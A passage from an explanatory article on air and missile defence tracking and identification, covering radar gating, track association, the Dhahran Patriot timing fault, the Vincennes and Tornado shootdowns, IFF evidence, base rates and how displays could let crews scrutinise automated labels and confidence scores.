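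The same variances set the size of the gate. Here the measurement and the prediction should typically differ by about 22 m, the square root of 500. A gate of three times that distance accepts any measurement within 67 m of the prediction, so the one at 49,970 m passes.

The formula for the new variance does not use the measurement, so the filter would report a typical error of 9 m even if the radar had measured 49,940 m, and even if that echo had come from a different aircraft. The figure shows how accurate the track is if the software is following the right object and its assumptions about its sensors are correct. To check those assumptions, an operator has to see the gap between the tracker's prediction and the radar's measurement.

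Association is easy when the gate contains one measurement, but suppose it contains a second at 50,050 m. The simplest rule uses the nearest measurement. Joint probabilistic data association, which *State Estimation* (2026) describes, instead updates the track with a probability-weighted combination of all the candidates. If the software gives the first measurement a probability of 0.75 and the second 0.25, the estimate becomes 49,992 m, which lies between the two candidates and may match neither. A third family of methods keeps several possible associations until later measurements show which is correct, but this takes more computing time.

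*Causal Neural Set Filtering for Online Multi-Target Tracking* (Liu and Dai, 2026) describes a learned tracker that keeps this structure. It predicts motion, matches measurements to tracks roughly one to one and makes an adjusted Kalman update. The software confirms or deletes each track based on a running probability that the object exists. In simulations with up to 16 targets, the tracker's average error was 0.88 on a standard score that penalises wrong positions, missed objects and false ones. The best of three classical trackers scored 1.07, although Liu and Dai had given all three the true settings for motion, noise and clutter. In the most crowded simulation, the new tracker outperformed an older learned one because its positions were more accurate, although it missed slightly more objects and reported slightly more false ones.

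Its main limitation, according to Liu and Dai, is that it reduces prolonged uncertainty about which detections belong to which track to a single estimate. The screen cannot show the operator two rival explanations if the tracker has already averaged them.

Learned detection and tracking can also interact badly. The tracker that Sweeney and colleagues used starts tracks more quickly from confident detections, so an overconfident detector might create false tracks faster in unfamiliar clutter of the kind Zang and colleagues studied. Neither team tested that combination.

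### How a real object's track goes wrong

When the radar stops receiving an object's echo, the software usually continues the track by prediction alone, which operators call coasting, and the symbol keeps moving as before. Suppose the speed estimate in the example has a typical error of 20 m/s. After five seconds without a measurement, the typical position error has grown from 9 m to about 100 m, and the gate reaches about 300 m either side of the prediction. If the object turns sharply, it may leave the gate. The software then drops the old track and starts a new one with a new number and no history.

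A wide gate may also contain another object's echo. If two aircraft cross while their estimated positions are uncertain, each track can continue with the other aircraft's measurements. The screen then shows two aircraft flying smoothly on, with their labels exchanged.

Several sensors can cover each other's gaps, but combining them introduces new errors. If one radar's north alignment is off by 0.3 degrees, it will place an object 50 km away about 260 m to one side. Software set to allow errors of only 10 or 20 m will treat this as a second object. The crew then sees two threats instead of one and may fire an interceptor at each. If the designer loosens the matching rule to prevent this, the software may merge two missiles that fly close together, and one will arrive with no interceptor assigned to it.

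Sensors and command posts also pass tracks to each other, sometimes under new numbers. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes had to deal with a reused track number shortly before shooting down an airliner. More of this exchange is coming. The first large tests of Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, aimed partly to validate new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

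### Dhahran, 25 February 1991

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran and killed 28 soldiers. Alpha Battery, the Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base, did not fire. The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, traced the failure to tracking software that searched for the missile in the wrong place (*Patriot Missile Defense*, 1992).

The system's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second. To predict a missile's position, the computer had to convert this count to seconds by multiplying it by 0.1. But 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. This made the converted times too small by about one part in a million. The error was negligible at first but grew with every hour the system ran.

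Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so if both times are too small by nearly the same amount, subtracting one from the other removes almost all of the error. According to Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the error remained because programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to help Patriot cope with fast ballistic missiles, but had not inserted it everywhere it was needed. The software therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the whole accumulated error in the result. Patriot would have tracked better with the old conversion throughout.

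GAO calculated the effect on the range gate, which is Patriot's version of the gate described above:

| Hours of continuous running | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot's radar first searched its whole beam. When it found something that resembled a Scud, it calculated a range gate and from then on processed only what appeared inside that gate. Army officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which would happen after about 20 hours of operation. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours. At that rate, its gate was off by about 250 per cent, so the radar could have detected the Scud in its search and then discarded the measurements needed to confirm it.

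On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data that showed a 20 per cent shift in the gate after eight hours of running. Officials released a software correction on 16 February, but they assumed that nobody else ran the system for so long and did not work out when it would stop tracking. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

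Accounts differ on when the new software arrived and how certain the cause was. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), based on Army documents, reports that the software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a lobby group for missile defence, reports that it reached Riyadh that day and Dhahran two days later, which would reconcile the accounts. The Seattle Times also reports that Army investigators considered the software fault the most likely cause but thought the exact cause would never be known for sure. GAO, which checked the code itself, expressed no such doubt.

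### Which display could have revealed the fault

There is little evidence about what Alpha's crew saw. Orr (1991) writes in *Patriot info*, a summary of a magazine report, that the crew received warnings by voice and data link but had no target on the display. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance also describes an early-warning track that reached the batteries by data link, and one battery that detected the Scud but could not confirm it.

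Major Larry Hollars, who commanded the battalion, told investigators that he watched the Scud on a monitor in his bunker as it came within about 20 miles of the air base, and that he could see Alpha's radar was not tracking it. Alpha's console could have shown the same problem with an alert for an outside track that was inside the battery's coverage but had no matching local track. At about 3,750 miles an hour, the Scud would cover 20 miles in 19 seconds, and a restart took at least 60 seconds. An alert at that point might have prompted another battery to engage or people to take cover, but it would have had to come much earlier for Alpha to engage the Scud itself.

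A running-time counter would have warned the crew early enough only if it also showed a limit, because they had no reason to think 100 hours was a problem. The Army could have set the limit from the Israeli data, and "restart before 20 hours" would have been an easy instruction to follow.

The gap between predicted and measured positions is the most promising candidate for display, because it could have exposed the fault before anyone knew its cause. Random errors average out, so an offset that always points the same way and grows from day to day means that something is wrong with the sensor or the software. After eight hours, Patriot's gate was already off by 55 m, a fifth of its width. Patriot had no built-in recorder, but the Israelis had attached portable ones to theirs and found the shift in this kind of data. US commanders had access to the same recorders but feared that they might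 shut the system down.

A battery that has tracked nothing recently has no offsets to show on that display. Tracking aircraft might have provided some. The shift is proportional to the target's speed, so an aircraft flying at 250 m/s would have been about 86 m off after 100 hours, if the same faulty calculation handled aircraft. Otherwise, the system would need to run a simulated Scud through its tracking software at intervals. An ordinary self-test would probably have passed, because the radar and the computer were both working as built.

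### What the crew should be able to see

An area of the screen may be empty because nothing is there or because no working sensor covers it, and operators need to know which. Coverage depends on height as well as distance. Over flat ground, a radar antenna 10 m up can detect an object flying at 30 m only within about 36 km, however powerful the radar is. A coverage map drawn for high-flying aircraft would overstate the range at which the radar can detect a low drone or cruise missile, so the crew should be able to set the height the map is drawn for.

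The same map should also show sensor health. The Intercept (2024) quotes an airman who served at Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan, as saying that its radar was broken 80 per cent of the time he was there. A complete breakdown is easy to notice, but a display also has to reveal when a sensor has become unreliable while still producing detections, like the detectors in unfamiliar clutter or the Patriot computer at Dhahran. To detect this, the software has to compare the sensor's output with an outside reference, such as another radar, an aircraft in a known position or a test target.

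For each track, the operator needs to know which sensors support it and when they last measured the object. Only independent measurements should count as support. If a radar sends its track to two command posts and both send it back, the software may list three sources when only one radar detected the object. The time since the last measurement shows whether the track is coasting. It should appear in seconds because a five-second gap means something different for a missile than for an airliner.

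The screen should show a track's predicted and measured positions together, with the uncertainty around them. It should also keep a history of when tracks merge, split or change number. An operator who has spent a minute establishing that track 14 is friendly needs to know if that number now refers to a different object, or if the friendly aircraft is now track 31.

### Letting the crew correct a track

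The least drastic way to correct a track is to gather more evidence. An operator who doubts a track should be able to direct a radar to look at that spot again or request a measurement from another sensor. Each extra look takes radar time from the rest of the search, so when the radar is busy, the control should show how much search time would be lost.

If an operator drops a false track while its source is still there, the software may create the same track again on the next scan, and the operator would have to keep deleting it during an attack. Blocking all new tracks in that area would prevent this, but it could also hide a real missile. A safer control leaves the track on the screen, marks it as doubtful and prevents the software from assigning an interceptor to it until an operator clears it. If the evidence changes, the crew can restore the track with its history intact. In 1991, such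 a control would have stopped some of the shots at false targets only if the crew had been able to use it, which they were not in automatic mode.

Operators also need to split a track that combines two objects and merge two tracks that describe the same object. A wrong merge is usually more dangerous than a wrong split, because it can remove a real missile from the screen, whereas a wrong split may waste an interceptor. The interface could therefore show the measurements behind both tracks before a merge and keep the two sets separate afterwards so that the operator can undo it. Splits and merges, like corrected labels, have to carry through to everything based on the old tracks.

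### Alerts and information on request

A screen that displayed all of this for every track would be unreadable. With 30 tracks and a 0.9 chance of detection per scan, an average of three tracks miss a measurement on each scan, so alerts for every miss would be almost constant. If misses are independent, an alert triggered by three consecutive misses on the same track would occur about once every 33 scans, or roughly every two minutes with four-second scans. Limiting the alert to tracks that are heading for a defended place or already have an interceptor assigned would make it rarer.

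The choice can follow what the operator would do with the information:

| Information | Normal display | When to alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor coverage | Shaded area on the map | A sensor fails and leaves a gap towards a defended place |
| Sensor health | Small status line, with running time and its limit | A limit is near, or tracks show a steady offset |
| Supporting sensors | On request, and automatically for any proposed target | An outside sensor reports a threat that the local radar should see but does not |
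| Age of last measurement | Changed symbol while the track is coasting | A proposed target has missed several measurements |
| Uncertainty | Ellipse around the selected track | It grows too large for a reliable shot |
| Predicted and measured positions | On request | The gap is too large or too consistent to be random |
| Merges, splits and new numbers | Log beside the map | The change affects a proposed target or a friendly aircraft |

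Some experiments suggest that an ellipse is a better default than a percentage for showing uncertainty. A review by Australia's defence research organisation, DST Group, found that static symbols for uncertainty generally worked better than animated ones. In one target identification task, people did worse when a written confidence level was added to the symbol. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier gains from showing uncertainty spatially in a submarine-locating task and from using blurred or blended icons in a radar identification task.

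The log of merges and new numbers needs to stay on the screen because people miss changes while they are looking elsewhere. In *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events*, naval command-and-control personnel watched a display with only eight objects of interest, and on nearly a third of the trials they needed two or more attempts to identify the one that had changed. A Patriot crew may have several times as many objects to watch.

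On 28 January 2024 a drone killed three soldiers at Tower 22. An early military investigation concluded that the base had never detected it, but according to Stars and Stripes (2025), the full report found that an unknown object had appeared on the screen about four minutes before the explosion. The watch team and its camera were following a friendly drone as it landed. Soldiers recalled two objects that they took for birds or thought were too far away to matter, and the radars did not classify what they detected. Investigators also blamed exhaustion, poor training and confusion about who could raise the alarm, so a better display would have solved only part of the problem.

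An automatic pop-up is the obvious remedy. *Securing the Skies* (Oo, Dove and colleagues, 2025), a study by cadets and staff at West Point, examined the interface of FAAD C2, the Army's command system for defence against drones, rockets and mortars. It proposed that the interface automatically open the details of any aircraft that exceeds a set speed and is heading for a base, and that urgent alerts be red instead of orange. With these and four other changes, the interface's score rose from 56.5 to 69.2 out of 100. The score combines measures such as time to a firing decision, number of clicks and operator satisfaction, with weights the team chose. It does not show how much the pop-up contributed.

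The speed rule might well have failed at Tower 22, where people heard a low whirring like a lawn mower's just before the explosion. The manufacturer's version opens the details of new tracks that the system has already classified as hostile or suspect, so it would not have helped with an object that nobody had classified. An alert for any approaching track that no operator has examined within, say, 30 seconds would have covered this case. It would also go off for birds, so a designer would have to count how many alerts it produces on a normal night at the base before adopting it.

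## Identifying what the object is

Before deciding what to do about a tracked object, the crew needs to know its classification (missile, aircraft, drone or debris), its identity (friendly, neutral or hostile) and its intent (what it is about to do).

Knowing an object's type, identity or intent does not settle the other two. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes, in the Persian Gulf, was watching an Iranian P-3, a military patrol aircraft. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the Americans knew its type and its owner, so they asked by radio what it was doing. The P-3's crew answered that they were on a search mission and would stay away, and Vincennes left them alone. About six minutes later the ship shot down an Iranian airliner whose type, identity and intent the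 ship's crew had all misjudged, taking it for an attacking F-14 fighter.

Classifying an object as an incoming missile can lead a crew to treat it as hostile by default. Few crews would stop to ask who owns a missile flying straight at them, and their rules may let them fire at it in self-defence. If the object is really a friendly aircraft, it is possible that nobody will check whose it is.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

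IFF has several modes. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises an inquiry discussed below, describes two. Mode 4 is encrypted, so a valid reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. Mode 1 is an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used over Iraq in 2003. Civil aircraft reply on Mode 3, which the Vincennes investigators considered the least reliable for identification because any aircraft can send it. Airliners do not carry Mode 4, so the lack of a Mode 4 reply does not show whether an aircraft is an airliner or an enemy.

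An object's flight profile (its speed, height and path) is mainly evidence of its type. A ballistic missile is easy to recognise by its speed and steep arc. It is harder to tell an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions, from a fast jet descending towards a nearby runway. Debris takes a few seconds to recognise, because light fragments slow down more than a heavy warhead as the air thickens.

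An aircraft's position in an air corridor is evidence of its identity. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reports on a 2003 Army briefing that calls this "procedural" identification, in which friendly aircraft keep to agreed areas and crews hold fire there. "Positive" identification relies on electronic means such as IFF. Corridors are less helpful when they take up much of the airspace. In 1988 they covered more than half of the Persian Gulf, and an attacker could have hidden in one.

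Emissions can be very informative if a ship or battery detects a radar that only one type of aircraft carries. But detecting no emissions is, again, weak evidence. An F-14 could fly with its radar off, and the airliner's weather radar had such a narrow beam that none of the three US ships nearby detected it.

An object's radar signature is the pattern in its echo. The strength of the echo depends heavily on the object's angle to the radar, so it is a poor guide to size. The radar operators on Vincennes could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Radars with finer resolution can estimate an object's length or pick up the flicker from turning engine blades and rotors. These measurements take radar time and require the object to be at a suitable angle.

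Finally, a data link can bring in other units' conclusions, but these only count as extra evidence if those units used their own sensors. A US radar aircraft joined the ships' data network while the airliner was in flight. Its crew could see the airliner's track, though their own sensors never detected it.

### Missing replies and rare enemies

How far a piece of evidence should move the crew depends on how much more often it comes from hostile objects than from others:

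**odds of hostile, after = odds before × (chance of this evidence from a hostile object / chance of it from any other object)**

Suppose one track in 1,000 is hostile, hostile objects never reply to IFF, and 10 per cent of the others also fail to reply. Out of 1,000 tracks, the crew would see about 101 silent ones, and about 100 of those would be harmless. Silence therefore raises the probability that a track is hostile from 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent.

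An aircraft that isn't hostile may fail to reply to an identification query for many reasons. Its transponder may be broken, or either the aircraft or the battery may have the wrong codes. According to the Army briefing, transponders in exercises had also become overloaded with queries, so adding more batteries that all send the same query can leave each with fewer replies.

Repeating the interrogation helps with some of these causes. If the 10 per cent of failures occur at random, two missed replies in a row multiply the odds that the track is hostile by 100, which raises the probability to about 9 per cent. If the transponder is broken, further missed replies add no evidence beyond the first.

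The same arithmetic applies to software that combines all the evidence into one label. Suppose it labels 99 per cent of hostile objects correctly and wrongly labels 1 per cent of the others as hostile. If one object in 1,000 is hostile, the software produces on average 0.99 correct "hostile" labels and 9.99 false ones per 1,000 objects, so a "hostile" label is right about 9 per cent of the time.

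| Situation | Hostile objects | Other objects | Correct "hostile" labels | False "hostile" labels | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 1 | 999 | 0.99 | 9.99 | 9% |
| Iraq, 2003 | 9 | 41,000 | 8.9 | 410 | 2% |
| Heavy raid | 50 | 50 | 49.5 | 0.5 | 99% |

Better detection would barely change the first row. For the label to be right 90 per cent of the time, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 9,000.

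According to the Defense Science Board's summary report on Patriot (2005), Patriot batteries in Iraq engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. About 60 batteries were in the field, so if every battery had seen every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to make a mistake. The true number was lower, but the board also puts it in the millions.

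Patriot's rate of fatal errors was therefore closer to one in a million than to the 1 per cent in the table. It still killed friendly crews, because there were so many friendly flights. (Nobody has published how often the software mislabelled an aircraft without anyone firing at it.)

The board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly". Exercises had already shown this, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training of crews to trust the software, an approach it thought suited to heavy missile attacks. As the table shows, a crew that believes every "hostile" label will nearly always be right in a raid but nearly always wrong on a quiet day, even with the same software. The board recommended more operator control, with new displays and software to support it, and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

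### What the screens on USS Vincennes showed

Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airliners and Iranian fighters used. The USS Vincennes was almost directly under its route, fighting Iranian gunboats. The flight lasted seven minutes, and the ship's captain, William Rogers, knew of a possible air threat for less than four of them. The airliner was climbing through 13,500 feet when two of the ship's missiles hit it, killing all 290 people on board.

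The F-14 label came from an IFF reading. An operator selected the new track and saw a Mode 2 reply with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. But the airliner was replying only on Mode 3. The operator's IFF unit accepted replies from a set range that did not move with the selected track, so for nearly 90 seconds it stayed on the airport while the airliner flew away. The Mode 2 reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, carried further than usual by the weather. The operator had no indication that the reply and the aircraft were in different places. The ship's main computer never linked a Mode 2 reply to the track, so two displays in the same room showed conflicting information, and no alert warned the crew of the conflict.

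Another crew member then added "F-14" to the track on the large screens that the captain and his senior officers used. When an officer stood up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement. The officer's doubt was only spoken, while the label stayed on the screen for everyone to see.

The large screen also showed the airliner's corridor as a single line. The corridor was 20 miles wide, and the aircraft was less than four miles from the centre. Rogers treated this distance as evidence against its being an airliner, because the airliners he had seen before had kept to the centre line. A shaded band covering the corridor's full width would have shown that the aircraft was well inside it.

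Altitude was the most serious gap. The large screens could not display it. The smaller consoles gave it as a number, so an operator had to remember the previous number to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The ship's recordings show a steady climb from take-off. But in the last half-minute or so before Rogers decided to fire, an operator kept reporting over the voice circuit that the aircraft was descending, and several others later remembered it descending. One recalled an altitude of 7,700 feet at 15 miles, where the system had recorded 11,000.

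The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted what people saw, or that someone had read out the range as an altitude. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, instead attributes the mistake to a reused track number. Vincennes had first numbered the aircraft's track 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS Sides, numbered it 4131. The computers merged the two tracks under 4131 and later reused 4474 for a US Navy jet more than 100 miles away. According to Cox, Rogers asked about 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

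Because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, the investigators concluded that no mix-up of track numbers had occurred. This does not rule out Cox's account, which concerns the old number, 4474. The recordings give that account some support. About two minutes before the launch, an operator called up 4474 for five seconds, when the number belonged to another aircraft. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, compared with about 360 for the airliner, and the ship's own report later gave the target's speed as 445 knots. Still, one wrong look-up would not easily explain why the reports of a descent continued until the missiles left the ship.

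Rogers also took the aircraft's silence as a sign of intent. Vincennes had sent repeated warnings on the military and civil distress frequencies. The investigators thought the pilot was probably too busy to be listening to the civil frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. Cox adds that the ship never tried the air traffic control frequencies, where the pilot was talking. As with a missing IFF reply, the sender of an unanswered warning cannot tell whether the aircraft refused to respond or the message never arrived.

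The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the errors about the IFF reading and the altitude probably did not change the decision, because the unidentified aircraft had come from a military airfield, kept approaching and ignored warnings. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his computer's data.

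Sides offers a partial test. Its sensors showed the same climb, and its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat. Two of his crew thought it was a pilgrimage flight. But the crew had an easier job because nobody was attacking Sides and the aircraft was not heading for the ship.

The investigators recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the IFF unit's range follow the selected track. Crowe added that the large screen should show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays. All of these changes would have made information the ship had already measured easier to see.

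### A Tornado labelled as a missile

In the 2003 case, the computer itself misidentified the aircraft. On the night of 22 March, two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a US Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew queried the track by IFF, got no reply and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

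The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal, citing a US Central Command report, says the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks and fired when the aircraft was 25 km away.

Ministry of Defence investigators found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered many types from around the world. The investigators thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's descent and its lack of an IFF reply both matched the criteria.

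This made the crew's check much weaker than it looked. An officer who saw a missile symbol and then got no IFF reply from the object could reasonably treat these as two independent pieces of evidence, but the symbol already depended on the missing reply. The crew could not see this on the console because, as MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes, the display presented the computer's conclusions as icons.

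The battery received no IFF reply from the Tornado for two reasons. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure. The battery could not try Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes, possibly because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. A screen that showed only "no reply" would not have shown the operator that the battery had interrogated the aircraft in Mode 4 but not in Mode 1.

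The Tornado's crew had the same problem in their cockpit. Some power failures did not trigger a warning, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedure for flying without IFF. The ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, but the investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The head of RAF Strike Command asked for a check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure.

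Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, suggested that interference between nearby Patriot radars was another possible cause of the 2003 shootdowns, because it might have created false targets that the software matched to real aircraft. The broad criteria better explain the Tornado shootdown. The British investigators had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, and its actual flight path was enough to produce the wrong label.

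They also concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change. If it had really been an anti-radiation missile, the crew might have been killed while they waited. To decide sensibly whether to wait, the crew needed to know that the object could be an aircraft on its way to the air base, and that its path over the next few seconds would help them tell an aircraft from a missile.

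A prominent display of the computer's conclusion would have helped the crew of the Vincennes, whose computer had the correct altitude and IFF mode. For the Patriot crew, it would have made the computer's mistake more convincing. To work in both cases, an interface must show the evidence behind the conclusion.

More recent friendly-fire losses add little evidence about what a missile battery's crew could see. On 2 March 2026, local time, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran, and all six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could mean missiles on the ground or fighters in the air. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports, quoting people familiar with the matter, that at least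 one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. Central Command declined to comment on that. Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* that another US aircraft caused the loss of an F-16 on 4 December 2026.

### What a confidence score means

The Pentagon now wants AI to do more of this work. In September 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit was looking for software to combine radar, satellite, video and intelligence data into a constantly updated picture of space and missile threats. The unit said that existing tools have trouble telling closely spaced objects apart and keeping their models of threats current (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*).

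The software should produce "confidence-scored alerts" for analysts, operators who supervise an automated process, or other machines. It should display results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. Five seconds would use a sixth of the crew's 30 seconds in the earlier 100 km example. The unit also asks for "intuitive, human-readable visualizations", but Peck mentions no requirement to show the reasons for an alert, a rival explanation or proof that the confidence scores are accurate.

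A score of 90 per cent is only useful if it is calibrated. If well-calibrated software gives 200 tracks a 90 per cent chance of being hostile, about 180 of them will be hostile. Engineers test calibration by grouping past tracks by score and comparing each group's average score with the share that turned out to be hostile.

A good score has to be calibrated and also separate hostile tracks from the rest. If one track in 1,000 were hostile, software that gave every track a 0.1 per cent chance of being hostile would be perfectly calibrated but would never pick out a threat.

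A score can also lose its calibration when the mix of traffic changes. Suppose engineers calibrate the software on exercises in which half the tracks are hostile, and it gives a track a score of 90 per cent. That score means a hostile object is nine times as likely as any other to produce the evidence. If only one track in 1,000 is hostile, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or about a 1 per cent chance that the track is hostile. The display should therefore show what share of tracks the software assumes are hostile. If the crew can change that assumption, the display should also show how the score changes, because people can misjudge the share too. On Vincennes, warnings of an attack around the Fourth of July had led the crew to expect one.

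Unfamiliar objects are harder to deal with. Many classifiers give each class they know a raw score and convert the raw scores into probabilities:

**probability of a class = exp(its raw score) / sum of exp(raw score) over all known classes**

Suppose the raw scores are 6 for a missile, 2 for an aircraft and 1 for a drone. The formula gives a missile about 98 per cent. If an unfamiliar object fits every class badly and scores −4, −8 and −9, the formula gives the same figure, because it depends only on the differences between scores. The figure shows that the object looks more like a missile than like an aircraft or a drone, but not whether it looks much like any of them.

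A common correction divides all raw scores by a constant that engineers choose using data with known answers. Dividing by two lowers both results from 98 to about 82 per cent. This reduces general overconfidence, but the strange object still gets the same percentage as the ordinary missile. The radar detectors that Zang and colleagues tested in unfamiliar seas also kept reporting high confidence as their errors increased.

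A better display would report which class fits best and how well it fits compared with the training examples. If even the best fit is poor, the label should be "unfamiliar", with no percentage. This would not have saved the Tornado, whose descent fitted the missile criteria well. A measure of unfamiliarity catches objects that resemble nothing in the training data, but it can miss an aircraft that resembles a missile.

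### Showing the case for and against a label

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that operators need to understand the situation and how the system makes its targeting decisions, including known weaknesses such as errors in classifying tracks, and to be able to scrutinise the system's judgement. Training can cover the general weaknesses, but to scrutinise a particular label within a minute, an operator needs the relevant facts displayed beside it.

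For the Tornado, a panel could have shown this:

| Item | What the crew could have seen |
|---|---|
| Best-fitting class | Anti-radiation missile |
| Rival explanation | Friendly aircraft descending to Ali Al Salem, IFF not working |
| Evidence for a missile | Descending towards this battery |
| Evidence for the rival | Speed and height match the published return procedure |
| IFF Mode 4 | Asked, no reply (already counted in the classification) |
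| IFF Mode 1 | Not asked, codes not loaded |
| Other units | No direct data link; nearby battery available by radio |
| What to watch for | A turn, or a change in the descent |

The software could have filled in the rival explanation only if someone had loaded the base's return procedures. In 2003 the people who wrote those procedures had not considered the positions of the Patriot batteries, so filling in that explanation would have required better planning as well as a better screen.

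The normal display could show only the best-fitting class, with a mark if another class is also plausible, and open the full panel when the software proposes a track as a target. Designers also have to limit what counts as plausible, because crews will soon ignore the marks if every real missile is marked as a possible airliner.

The interface must show the source and age of each piece of evidence. On the USS Vincennes, the label "F-14" looked like an established fact. An entry such as "one Mode 2 reply, four minutes ago, from a point behind the aircraft" would have shown how little evidence supported the label. The interface must also show trends in altitude and speed, with an arrow or a short line for example, so that operators don't have to remember earlier readings.

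IFF needs more than two symbols:

| IFF status | What it tells the operator | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Valid encrypted reply | Strong evidence of a friendly aircraft | Hold fire unless other evidence is very strong |
| Reply from another position | May belong to another aircraft | Move the query to the track and repeat it |
| Asked, no reply | Weak evidence against a friendly aircraft | Try another mode or ask another unit |
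| Not asked | Nothing | Ask |
| Codes missing or equipment faulty | Nothing | Load the codes, repair it or use another unit's result |

A battery can test its own interrogator, but not the transponder on an aircraft it has not identified. Interrogators can still fail in service, as the cruiser USS Gettysburg's did before the ship shot down a US fighter in 2024. Units that share their IFF results could show that an aircraft has not replied to any of them since take-off. If they have tracked it since it left a friendly base, the lack of replies suggests a broken transponder.

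It is best to list what the object has done and let the officer judge its intent, as in "Closing, climbing, two warnings sent on the distress frequency, no answer". A label such as "attacking" invites the officer to accept someone else's judgement. The list should give the frequency of each warning, because an aircraft that doesn't answer may not have been listening on that frequency.

Any confidence figure should come from tests on traffic similar to that on the screen. If no such tests exist, the display should show "not calibrated" instead of a percentage. Researchers have studied how people respond when they know an aid's reliability, but no way of presenting the figure will help if it is wrong.

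The operator needs separate controls for classification, identity and intent. Changing "missile" to "aircraft" should immediately withdraw any permission to fire that applies only to missiles, even if nobody yet knows whose aircraft it is. The operator should also be able to repeat an IFF query in another mode, and to attach a doubt to a track so that it appears on every screen that shows the label, because the officer on Vincennes who suspected the track was a commercial aircraft could only say so aloud.

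An operator's correction to a label should stay in place until someone changes it. Otherwise the software may read the same flight profile a second later and restore the wrong label. If strong new evidence contradicts the correction, the software should raise an alert and show that evidence, but leave the label unchanged until the operator decides.

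## Choosing which threats to engage and with which interceptors

Once the tracks have labels, the crew and the software must decide which to shoot at. Threat evaluation estimates how much harm each object could do and how soon. Weapon assignment then allocates interceptors to threats, which is hardest when there are not enough interceptors.

Both steps accept each track's identification label without checking it. *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007) describes a system in which only hostile and unknown tracks reach threat evaluation, which treats all of them as threats. If an airliner is labelled hostile or unknown, the software will therefore calculate how much of a threat it poses.

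### From a track to a score

Roux and van Vuuren divide threat into capability (the harm an object could do) and intent (whether the people controlling it want to do that harm). Intent is harder to assess because the software must infer it from speed, heading, height and radar emissions. With a ballistic missile, intent is rarely in doubt, so the evaluation depends mostly on where the missile will land, when, and what is there.

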